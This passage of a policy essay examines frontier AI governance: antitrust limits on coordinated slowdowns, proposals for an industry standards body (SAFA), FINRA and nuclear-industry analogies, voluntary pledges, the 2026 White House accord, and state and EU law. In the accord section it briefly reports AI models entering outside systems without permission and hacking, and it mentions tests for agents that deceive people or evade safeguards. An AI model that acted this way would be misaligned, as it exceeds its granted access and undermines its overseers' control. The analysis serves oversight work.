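The simplest legal remedy is for the government to make the rule itself. If a statute required every frontier developer to stop at a certain threshold, a company that stopped would be obeying the law, and Felstead says the antitrust problem would largely disappear. Antitrust law also protects rivals that lobby together for such a statute.

Informal government encouragement does not give companies immunity from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices said that federal officials had known about their buying programme and approved of it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because only Congress could decide how companies obtained it. The White House has reportedly asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree among themselves first, but that request will not protect them if they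 go beyond tests and incident reports and agree to hold back models.

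## Designs for an industry standards body

A common standard needs an organisation to keep its tests current, certify auditors and deal with companies that don't meet it. The labs already had an industry association for frontier safety in 2026, but three of its four founders decided to build a new body.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to support safety research, identify good practices and share information with governments. That October they appointed Chris Meserole as its first executive director. They and several philanthropists also set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside research, much of it on how to test models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum has published technical reports on assessing dangerous capabilities and putting safety frameworks into practice, and it runs the exchange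 of warnings that its members agreed to in 2025.

The Forum's reports are only advice. The Forum has no say in whether a member releases a model and has published no system of penalties. 李 describes the planned SAFA as a body that would have more power to carry out its decisions and might also test models itself.

The three companies could have tried to give the Forum those powers, but Meta is a member and Mark Zuckerberg opposes new rules. That is probably one reason they started again with a smaller group. They already had plenty of places to talk. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the Forum and at least six other standards groups in which OpenAI takes part.

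### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis wanted industry to pay most of the new body's costs. He explained in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that it would need a lot of money to attract top researchers and run large-scale tests. His model is FINRA, a non-profit funded by the firms it regulates and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as Deutscher (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*. Hassabis told Axios that independent experts should hold most of the seats on the board, with the rest going to industry, government and open-source developers.

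The body would first choose benchmarks and set a threshold on each. A model that met the thresholds would be "Frontier-class" and its developer a "Frontier Lab", regardless of country or whether the weights were open. All other models would be exempt. A Frontier Lab would share each new model up to 30 days before release, and testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. They would also check whether agents deceived people or tried to get around their safeguards.

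Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with national security tests. Some of those laboratories design nuclear weapons, so they can check a model's answers against classified knowledge that private testers don't have. After a model's release, the AI company would work with the standards body to fix any critical weakness.

Hassabis expected tests to lose their usefulness quickly and suggested replacing outdated ones perhaps every quarter. At first, the labs would help design the tests for their own models, and this stage has no fixed length. Later, the body would write tests that the labs never saw, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

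Frontier Labs would also be expected to publish model cards, vet key staff, protect their systems and fund enough safety research. Hassabis thought they would want the label, which he called "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset". In the voluntary stage, a lab would have almost nothing to lose except the label. In the two-company game at L = 20, a company gains 1 by shipping early, so the label would have to be worth more than 1 to the company to deter it, even if inspectors caught every violation. The label might be worth much more to a newcomer than to Google or OpenAI, which hardly need a certificate to show that they are at the frontier.

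Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the US. The label would then bring obligations as well as prestige, and a lab near the threshold might prefer a model that scored just below it. Foreign developers would also have to pass the tests if they wanted American customers. Kahn compares this with the US Food and Drug Administration, whose decisions many other countries rely on, but notes that the rule would not cover a model that a foreign government built for its own military.

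Hassabis wrote that the proposed body could go as far as "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs" if necessary. He didn't specify who would decide on one, what evidence they would need or how long it could last. Without a law authorizing it, a coordinated slowdown is the kind of agreement most likely to break competition law.

### How Altman's and Amodei's plans differ

OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted the government to have the central role. Six weeks before Hassabis published, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a larger role for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit. Anthropic published its own framework eight days after OpenAI's, together with Amodei's June essay.

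| | Hassabis | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A new body that industry pays for, with federal help | CAISI, plus outside assessors it certifies | A government agency or private evaluators it authorises |
| Which models | Those above set scores on benchmarks | The most capable | Those trained with over 10<sup>25</sup> operations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending |
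| When tests become compulsory | After a voluntary stage | Once CAISI has the staff and equipment | From the start |
| If a model fails | No US release, once tests are compulsory | The company decides, and publishes the findings and its response | The government can block or reverse the release |

The last row contains the main disagreement. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, called Anthropic's answer "sharply different" because OpenAI's evaluator cannot block a release. OpenAI would instead rely on publicity, since a company that released a model against CAISI's advice would have to disclose this and customers might object. Anthropic would add fines that are based on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with each violation.

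OpenAI also proposes a legal deadline for CAISI. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, a company could release its model without penalty. This would stop a slow agency from holding up products indefinitely, but a government that wanted weaker oversight could get it by cutting CAISI's budget.

In the *Financial Times* on July 1, Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to countries and companies that follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Axios likened Amodei's model to aviation regulation, Hassabis's to brokerage regulation and Altman's to nuclear inspection.

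Offering access should work best on countries without their own frontier models. It gives a rival lab much less reason to comply. SiliconANGLE also points out that inspectors can physically examine aircraft and enrichment plants, but outsiders see little of what happens inside a data centre.

### What SAFA would do

By September the three companies were working on something closer to Hassabis's design than to the other two, but without the federal supervision he wanted. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promised on September 9 that OpenAI would develop voluntary standards with other labs "with or without government support". He wanted to start with monitoring models for misaligned behaviour. According to The Information's unnamed sources, the companies hope to launch SAFA by early 2027 to support outside tests, write rules for incident reports, turn the labs'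 voluntary promises into specific practices and certify auditors. Making the promises specific may matter most, because the companies' safety frameworks use similar words for quite different thresholds. Certification could also become useful quickly, because the accord that the White House brokered in September includes safety audits, and somebody will have to decide which auditors are competent. SAFA may not be the only body that decides. California's legislature had by then passed one bill to register AI auditors and another to designate organisations that can assess AI risks, and Lehane announced OpenAI's support for both.

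The planners had not settled how SAFA would divide the work with CAISI. Some thought CAISI had too few resources for increasingly complicated tests and wanted to add more, according to 李. CAISI's leadership had also been unstable. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had earlier replaced its first choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic, Kahn reported. An industry body could pay better and might be more stable, but it would still need the government's classified knowledge to test whether models could help with weapons. One sensible division would leave those tests to CAISI and give SAFA the tests of how agents behave.

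The working group was also looking for a chief executive, a chair and a scientific adviser. Besides Condoleezza Rice and Sriram Krishnan, whom 金融界 describes as a former partner at the venture capital firm a16z, the people under discussion included:

- Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor
- Beth Barnes, the founder and chief executive of METR, as a possible scientific adviser
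- Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI and a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, also as a possible scientific adviser

Some of these people may no longer be under consideration. Choosing people from both parties would help SAFA survive a change of government. The two scientists know the subject very well, but SAFA would have to manage their ties to other organisations. One has ties to METR, which would presumably need SAFA's certificate to work as an auditor, and the other to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI.

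Nobody has reported what SAFA could do to a member that broke its rules. In a September 28 article, the latest detailed account of the plan, Stan writes that SAFA's enforcement powers "have not been set out". The membership rules were also undecided. These details may have changed since.

### How FINRA gets firms to comply

US law requires almost every brokerage firm that trades securities for the public to be a member of FINRA. FINRA inspects its members, fines those that break its rules, and can bar individual brokers from the industry. It can also expel a firm, which usually puts that firm out of business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, inspects FINRA, and can overturn its penalties.

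SEC supervision protects FINRA's members as well as investors. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm through a fast-track procedure until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court was concerned that a private body could put a company out of business before any public official had reviewed the case. An AI body that could keep a model off the market would probably face the same objection, so it would need a government agency to supervise it.

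It is unclear which agency that would be. The White House plan that Bloomberg reported in July would have used the SEC. Kahn writes that only the SEC has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies. This is slightly overstated, since the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a similar body for futures trading. Neither agency's authority was written with AI in mind, so Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law before an AI body could have powers like FINRA's.

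SAFA may have more to learn from FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, which began in 1939 with voluntary membership. A 1938 law allowed its members to deny non-members the trade discounts they gave one another, so a firm that stayed out lost money on ordinary business. Congress did not make membership compulsory until 1983.

The labs have no obvious equivalent of those discounts. Google could refuse to rent computing power to developers outside SAFA, but if it agreed with its rivals to do so, the excluded companies would have a strong antitrust case, whereas a statute permitted the brokers' arrangement.

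Without a statute, its members could still give SAFA some power by contract. Each lab could pay a deposit that it would lose if independent arbitrators found that it had skipped a required test. The deposit would have to be large enough to deter the lab from skipping tests, so it should probably depend on revenue, since an amount that would deter a start-up would not deter Google. A lab could leave when a test went badly, unless the contract required several months' notice and kept the rules in force during that period.

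Even FINRA's legal powers don't guarantee strict enforcement. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. In the game's terms, d × F is too small. Kahn also reports that SLCG, a consulting firm, found that FINRA labeled no high-risk firms "restricted" in the first year it had the power to do so, although SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved the label.

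### How nuclear operators police one another

The nuclear power industry relies on peer review more than brokers do. US utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island that March. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and grade the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but the heads of the other utilities learn them, so a chief executive with a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it.

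Embarrassment worked partly because an accident at one utility could badly hurt them all. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because another serious accident anywhere could have ended nuclear power in the US. Federal law also requires the owners of all the other reactors to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. AI labs also stand to lose from each other's accidents, but not because a law was designed to make them share the losses.

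Two outside organisations gave INPO's opinions more weight. The utilities' mutual insurer considered INPO's grades when setting premiums, so a poor grade cost money, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could shut a plant down.

INPO's peer pressure on the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania worked much better once the plant's owner needed the regulator's permission to restart it. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting enough change. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the two most senior executives left in 1988.

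SAFA would start with a weaker version of each support. No insurer plays a comparable role for frontier AI, and if one tried, most labs could probably operate without its cover. Labs have some reason to fear the government, which took Anthropic's models off the market in June. But it acted without published criteria, and a good report from SAFA would not protect a company from the same treatment. If officials promised to consider SAFA's findings before restricting a model, labs would have a much stronger reason to cooperate. OpenAI's June blueprint contains another possible source of pressure, a ban on federal agencies using frontier models that lack a recognised safety evaluation.

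The biggest difference is that AI labs compete for the same customers and staff, while nuclear utilities in 1979 mostly served separate regions and had little reason to hide good ideas from one another. The oil industry is a closer match in this respect. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, a presidential commission recommended that oil companies create a safety institute similar to INPO, but recognised that competition and trade secrets would make it harder to run. The commission also wanted the institute kept separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group. The companies set up their Center for Offshore Safety inside that group anyway. SAFA's founders also lobby heavily, so SAFA would be more credible if it took no part in their lobbying.

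### Costs for smaller developers

A large lab already has the lawyers, security staff and government contacts to get through a complicated approval process. Axios expected start-ups and open-source developers to have a much harder time, and reported fears that safety rules would entrench the biggest companies. If preparing a model for testing cost $20 million, that would be 0.04% of annual revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 10% of the money raised by a start-up with $200 million in funding. A 30-day wait also hurts a company more when it has only one product.

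All three chiefs' plans would exempt small developers, but on different terms. Anthropic's exemption depends partly on a company's size, so a small company with a dangerous model could escape the rules. Hassabis's depends only on the model, which covers the danger better but means a small company would face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious competitor to the labs that set up the body.

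The best solution is probably to keep Hassabis's definition and change who pays. FINRA bases part of its fees on each member's revenue. An AI body could do the same and test a small developer's first frontier model for free. The founders would then be paying to help a competitor, and that would be good evidence that they had not designed the body to keep competitors out. Changing the fees would not address the worry among some in the industry, reported by 李, that open-source developers will have no part in writing the rules. SAFA's planners also do not expect to evaluate many of these developers in the first round, though Hassabis's plan would at least give them seats on the board.

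David Sacks objects to the delay more than the cost. Fortune (2026) reported that he called a regulatory agency "a DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues, and argued that it would hold US companies back while China accepted no such limits. He preferred an industry body to direct federal regulation, but an industry body with too few testers would also have queues. OpenAI's deadline is one answer, but a better one would let the body extend the deadline once, with published reasons, if early results were alarming, so that a dangerous model didn't get through just because the testers ran out of time.

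### Founders as judges

In September Bill Gates said self-regulation was not enough for AI. Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive and British deputy prime minister, criticised the labs' self-policing at a conference in Amsterdam, according to Stan. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, had already called self-regulation "not viable" because of the conflicts of interest it creates.

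Hassabis proposes a board with an independent majority, and SAFA's planners want independent auditors. Both would help, but neither would remove the conflict of interest. FINRA's board has more members from outside the industry than from inside it, yet Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it. Much depends on who appoints the independent members and whether the labs can cut the budget after an unwelcome finding. To reassure critics, founders could pay several years' costs in advance and let outsiders fill vacancies on the board.

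The critics and OpenAI partly agree. Lehane wrote that industry standards should complement mandatory federal safeguards, not replace them. He also complained that the labs currently set most of their own rules, a system he called "private governance". Without government oversight, SAFA would also be private governance, shared by three companies.

The remaining dispute is whether a voluntary body makes a law more or less likely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised Hassabis's framework and wrote that outside testers should help develop standards that feed into policy, Axios reported. Legislators would then have working tests to copy, much as many states adopted a private association's electrical code. But a working industry body also gives politicians a reason to wait, so the warning that companies and officials create new bodies to ease public concern is worth taking seriously.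 The White House was already waiting for the three companies to agree before it did more.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs the AI safety organisation LawZero, accepts the practical case for starting with voluntary tests. But he wants "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones, along with independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. Hassabis's proposal doesn't set a date for the change or name anyone to decide when the tests are ready. SAFA's founders can't make their standard law, but they could set a deadline in its charter for publishing the first test results and jointly asking Congress to make the tests compulsory.

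## Pledges brokered by governments, how well they were kept, and the move to law

Three times since 2023, governments have persuaded rival AI companies to sign the same safety pledges. Governments can get a pledge much faster than they can pass a law, and pledges cover companies that might never join a body such as SAFA. But no court enforces these pledges, so their value depends on whether companies choose to keep them.

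### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and Cohere, joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test new models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated content, publish a report on each significant new model, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as disease. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation covered the same issues.

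In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments, using a detailed rubric that gave credit only for what a company had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

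A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, since companies have good reason not to describe their security in public. Some low scorers, including Apple, also build few models of the kind the commitments covered. The scores therefore measure disclosure better than conduct. Poor disclosure is still a serious problem for an agreement among rivals, because a company that can't see its competitors complying has little reason to trust them.

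Google and its critics disagreed about whether it had broken a promise with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google opened the model to the public on March 25, 2025, but did not publish a model card until April 16. Before then, it told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. That August, *Time* reported that 60 British lawmakers had accused Google of breaking its safety commitments, which Google denied. The critics had the better argument, because the 2023 text called for a report on every significant public release and free users had the model within days. But the text set no deadline and did not say whether an experimental version counted. A common standard would have to define "release" much more carefully.

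### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea got 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. This more international group included Mistral from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China, as well as Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Four more companies joined later.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, defining the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level. This is the closest rival labs have come to a shared release rule, although each company sets its own limit.

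Twelve of the 20 companies had published a framework by the end of 2025, according to METR. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit. It promised a final version within three months, missed that deadline in May, and published in August.

The frameworks were often vague. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices from across the twelve would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies gave a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate or said at what capability they would pause, which were the two things the Seoul promise most needed.

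The promise not to deploy has also proved easy to weaken. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause, which is hard to reconcile with what it signed in Seoul, and neither host government could do anything about it.

### How the executive order stalled

In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration considered measures firmer than another pledge. Stan (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that officials were negotiating release standards with the companies by early July, in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*. Senior officials met almost daily over the following weeks to discuss possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026).

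White House officials drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for companies that produce state-of-the-art models. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* cites two people who had seen a draft. The officials wanted the body to review advanced models and test them for risks before wide deployment. In mid-August they presented the idea to Trump and, separately, to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 凤凰网's *消息称扎克伯格与特朗普通话 反对建立全国AI监管机构* (2026).

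Trump and Mark Zuckerberg then spoke by phone in the week of August 17. 凤凰网 relays two accounts from unnamed people. A senior White House official said Zuckerberg opposed the plan. Another person said that Trump placed the call and that Zuckerberg did not ask him to change his position, only to choose appointees who shared Trump's view of AI. Even this milder request could have weakened the body, since Trump favours light regulation. Tech Times UK's *Zuckerberg Privately Warned Trump on AI Regulation* (2026) attributes a stronger argument to Zuckerberg, that "even a month" of delay could endanger the US lead over China.

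*US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reported on August 28 that work on the order had stalled. A week later, two options remained, according to *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). One was still a body like FINRA, and the other was a voluntary ratings scheme like the one the Motion Picture Association runs for films. Film ratings matter because many cinemas won't show an unrated film. AI companies mostly sell directly to their customers, so they could ignore a bad rating more easily. Constantin also described a pattern in which binding reviews proposed in Washington become voluntary after officials talk to the industry.

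According to Duprey (2026), in *Gang of 3*, Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk each called the White House in the second week of September to oppose the plan, and the proposed body "quietly disappeared". The order had already stalled in August, but the calls may have ended any chance of reviving it. Musk's call stands out because he publicly praised Hassabis's framework in July and sided with Amodei on slowing down at the end of the same week as the call. Zuckerberg and Huang had also opposed new rules publicly, so the order faced both private and public pressure, and it is impossible to say which mattered more.

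Even a signed order would have achieved only part of what Hassabis wanted, because a body with powers like FINRA's needs an act of Congress.

### What the companies signed in September 2026

Zuckerberg also came up with the replacement. He first discussed the idea with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping in late September, according to a source cited in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). Zuckerberg then consulted Huang and sent a draft to other executives. Five people familiar with the meeting confirmed to Politico that he was the main author, and two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped with the text (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start'*).

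On September 29, about a week after the dinner, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, Zuckerberg for Meta and Huang for Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but their companies, which had both signed pledges in 2023 and 2024, did not sign the accord.

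Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways".
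2. An internal team, with enough authority to do the job, checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

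The clause about hacking responds to recent events. Besides OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The board committee may be the accord's most useful part. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If the team that checks the controls reports directly to independent directors, executives will find it harder to suppress such a warning. The accord leaves a gap because it asks for controls during "training and deployment", and a company could claim that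 a test like OpenAI's in July is neither.

The accord's biggest omission is that it sets no conditions for release, such as a test that a model has to pass or a level of danger at which a company has to wait. If an auditor found that a company's controls had failed, the company could still release its model the next day, as long as it was working on the problem. In this respect the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments, which five of the accord's six signatories had joined at the 2024 summit. It goes further than those commitments on outside audits and directors' duties.

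Stan found that the pact also lacks penalties and a timeline. Companies appear free to choose their own auditors and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Trump told reporters that a board would oversee the safety of AI tools, but the pact provides only for a committee of each company's directors.

### What "morally binding" means

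Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. A company that breaks the accord faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. Mascellino notes that the accord created no new legal duties, and it names nobody who could sue to enforce it.

A broken promise could still lead to legal trouble indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. A company that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned would run a real risk of both. Saying nothing about its audits would be much safer, so these laws may encourage companies to stay quiet about the accord rather than follow it.

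### What the signatories have done since

Anthropic has done the most in public. In October it gave METR's evaluators employee-like access, and in November it announced its partnership with Accenture. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the accord had "advocated similar steps across the industry". But he had promised the access on September 12, more than two weeks before the signing, so the accord probably had little to do with that decision.

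OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research attack its system for monitoring internal agents, which is the kind of outside check the accord describes. Before it signed, OpenAI had also promised to give evaluators access. Its board has had a safety committee since 2024, so at least one of the layers was already partly in place. Google also had an internal body that reviewed the safety of its models.

It is much harder to tell what Meta, xAI and Nvidia have changed, because the accord does not require companies to report their progress. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, but they don't have to publish what they discuss. In 2025, Wang and colleagues had recommended that companies proactively disclose how they were meeting their commitments, in a form outsiders could verify. A short annual report from each signatory would have been an easy way to follow that advice.

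The signatories disagreed from the outset about whether more should follow. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg also told reporters outside the White House that it was a start and that the industry would do more.

### What a law can do that a pledge cannot

A law covers companies that refuse to sign the accord. Microsoft and Amazon can ignore the accord without breaking a promise, and any signatory can drop out when complying becomes expensive. A law with adequate penalties gives even a sceptical company a reason to comply, so the other companies have more reason to expect that it will.

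A law can also make companies disclose what they would rather hide. The companies in the 2025 study did worst on promises that outsiders couldn't check. A regulator with a right to see documents can check such promises without publishing anything that would help a thief or a competitor.

Finally, a statute can remove most of the antitrust risk companies face when they agree to hold back models, but encouragement from the White House cannot. This protection matters most for agreements that affect release dates or the pace of development, which may be one reason the accord avoids both subjects.

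### California and the European Union

The companies already face some binding rules. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to follow the safety frameworks they publish. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which goes further than most pledges.

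SB 53 could also give the accord some legal force. If a company wrote the four layers into its published framework, California's attorney general could fine it for ignoring them. But including them would be voluntary, and the company's lawyers might well advise against it.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that follow the code may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and they must give the Commission a report on the model by the time it goes on sale.

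Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta still has to obey the Act if it offers a covered model in Europe, whereas a pledge it refused to sign would have placed no obligation on it.

| | White House accord | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Frontier models, undefined | Trained with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Those posing systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
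| Outside assessment | Yes, by an assessor the company chooses | Not required, but the company must disclose any it used | Usually, for companies that follow the code |
| Before release | Nothing specific | Publish a report on the model | Assess and reduce risks, and report to the Commission under the code |
| If a model is dangerous | The company fixes the problem | The state cannot block it | The Commission can restrict or recall it |
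| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties differ greatly for a large lab. Suppose a company has $50 billion in annual revenue and expects to earn $5 billion from a new model. In the two-company game at L = 20, a company that ships early while its rival holds gains a tenth of the release's value, here $500 million. A $1 million fine would not deter it. The maximum EU fine would be $1.5 billion, which would deter the company if the Commission caught at least one violation in three and always imposed the full amount. Regulators rarely impose the full amount, so the chance of detection would have to be higher.

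Both laws mostly leave the first decision about a release to the developer. The EU can intervene afterwards, but it cannot undo an open-weight release.

### What Amodei and OpenAI want from Congress

Two of the five principles Amodei proposed in November have legal precedents. California's SB 53 requires some risk assessment, and the EU requires testing. A third, embedded evaluators, has so far been voluntary. The last two, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and pacing of the frontier as a whole, would be by far the hardest to write into law, because neither the EU nor California limits the speed of AI development and there is no agreed way to measure it.

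Amodei's plan has become more demanding since June, when he asked for mandatory tests and government power to block or reverse a release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described even that as far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Five months later he asked for limits on work that companies do long before they have a model to release.

Anthropic's position on state laws has gone back and forth. Quartz (2026) reported that in June the company wanted state rules to stay unless Congress passed something at least as strict. That is closer to Amodei's November essay than to the draft bill that leaked in between. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that states should be free to go further on frontier safety, but would let Congress override them on more ordinary subjects, such as deepfakes and labels on AI content. That would be a sensible compromise,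 because a company can obey fifty sets of safety rules by meeting the strictest, but fifty conflicting rules about labels would be a nuisance.

OpenAI also wants a federal law, but a milder one, with compulsory tests that could not block a release. The two companies could probably agree on a bill that required tests, audits and incident reports. But such a law would still leave the most important decision, whether to release a model, to the companies.

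### The case against mandates

Opponents of binding rules have a good argument about definitions, because a pledge can rely on a common-sense reading of a loose term such as "frontier model", but a court needs a precise one. An article on Lawfare warns that many state and federal bills treat AI as a static technology, so their definitions may not fit later models. California's SB 53 arguably has this problem already. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below its threshold, so some of the most capable models on the market may fall outside the state's reporting rule within a year of the rule taking effect.

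Legislation is also slow. Zuckerberg's accord went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until more than five years later. Even supporters of regulation aren't sure what the law should require. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) called the evaluation and governance of frontier AI a "young" discipline and was more confident about some of its proposals than others.

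The best answer to both points is to put the general duty in the statute and let an agency update the thresholds. But this gives the agency a lot of power, and opponents have reason to worry about how officials would use it. The administration froze Anthropic's models in June without published criteria. If the second account of Zuckerberg's phone call is right, he was already trying to influence who would run the new body. A president could use an agency that blocks releases to punish a company he disliked or protect one he favoured. Amodei's protections against political favouritism would help, as would a quick appeal to a court.

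The argument about China is weaker than it first appears, because a short, fixed testing period should set the US back only a little. An open-ended limit on pace could set it back a lot more. A month's delay matters if the American lead is only a few months, as Kimi K3 suggests it sometimes is. But OpenAI held back Astra for several weeks and Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, and both companies evidently thought these delays were acceptable. Companies can also do some of the testing while they prepare a product for sale.

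Trump prefers self-regulation and stressed it over government rules at the September meeting, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026). The record of pledges since 2023 counts against relying on self-regulation alone. The pledges had some value, since companies did publish frameworks and test their models, often before any law required it. But pledges were least reliable when they were costly to keep or hard to check, and both problems apply to a promise to hold back a finished model.

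### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. In early October, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) described executives already bracing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House.

A new majority makes a federal law more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto, so any new law will probably need Trump's consent.

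The accord could be the easiest starting point for legislation. Its signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and the White House was considering that, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Trump and Zuckerberg would find it awkward to fight a bill requiring what they had both signed. Congress could add a definition of a frontier model, a deadline, published audit summaries and a penalty tied to revenue. These additions would fix most of the accord's weaknesses, but it would still lack a release condition.

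State law is likely to be the main obstacle. In 2025 Senate Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, Amodei objected that AI was moving too fast for such a long freeze. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House (2026) later proposed a *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which Congress had not enacted by July.

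Republicans may demand that a federal law replace the state ones, while many Democrats will want to keep laws such as SB 53. A narrow compromise would override only state rules that duplicate the new federal duties. Congress could probably pass requirements for audits and incident reports on those terms. Trump would be much less likely to accept a power to block releases, and even less likely to accept a legal limit on the pace of development, unless another serious incident changed his mind.

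## Developers outside the agreement

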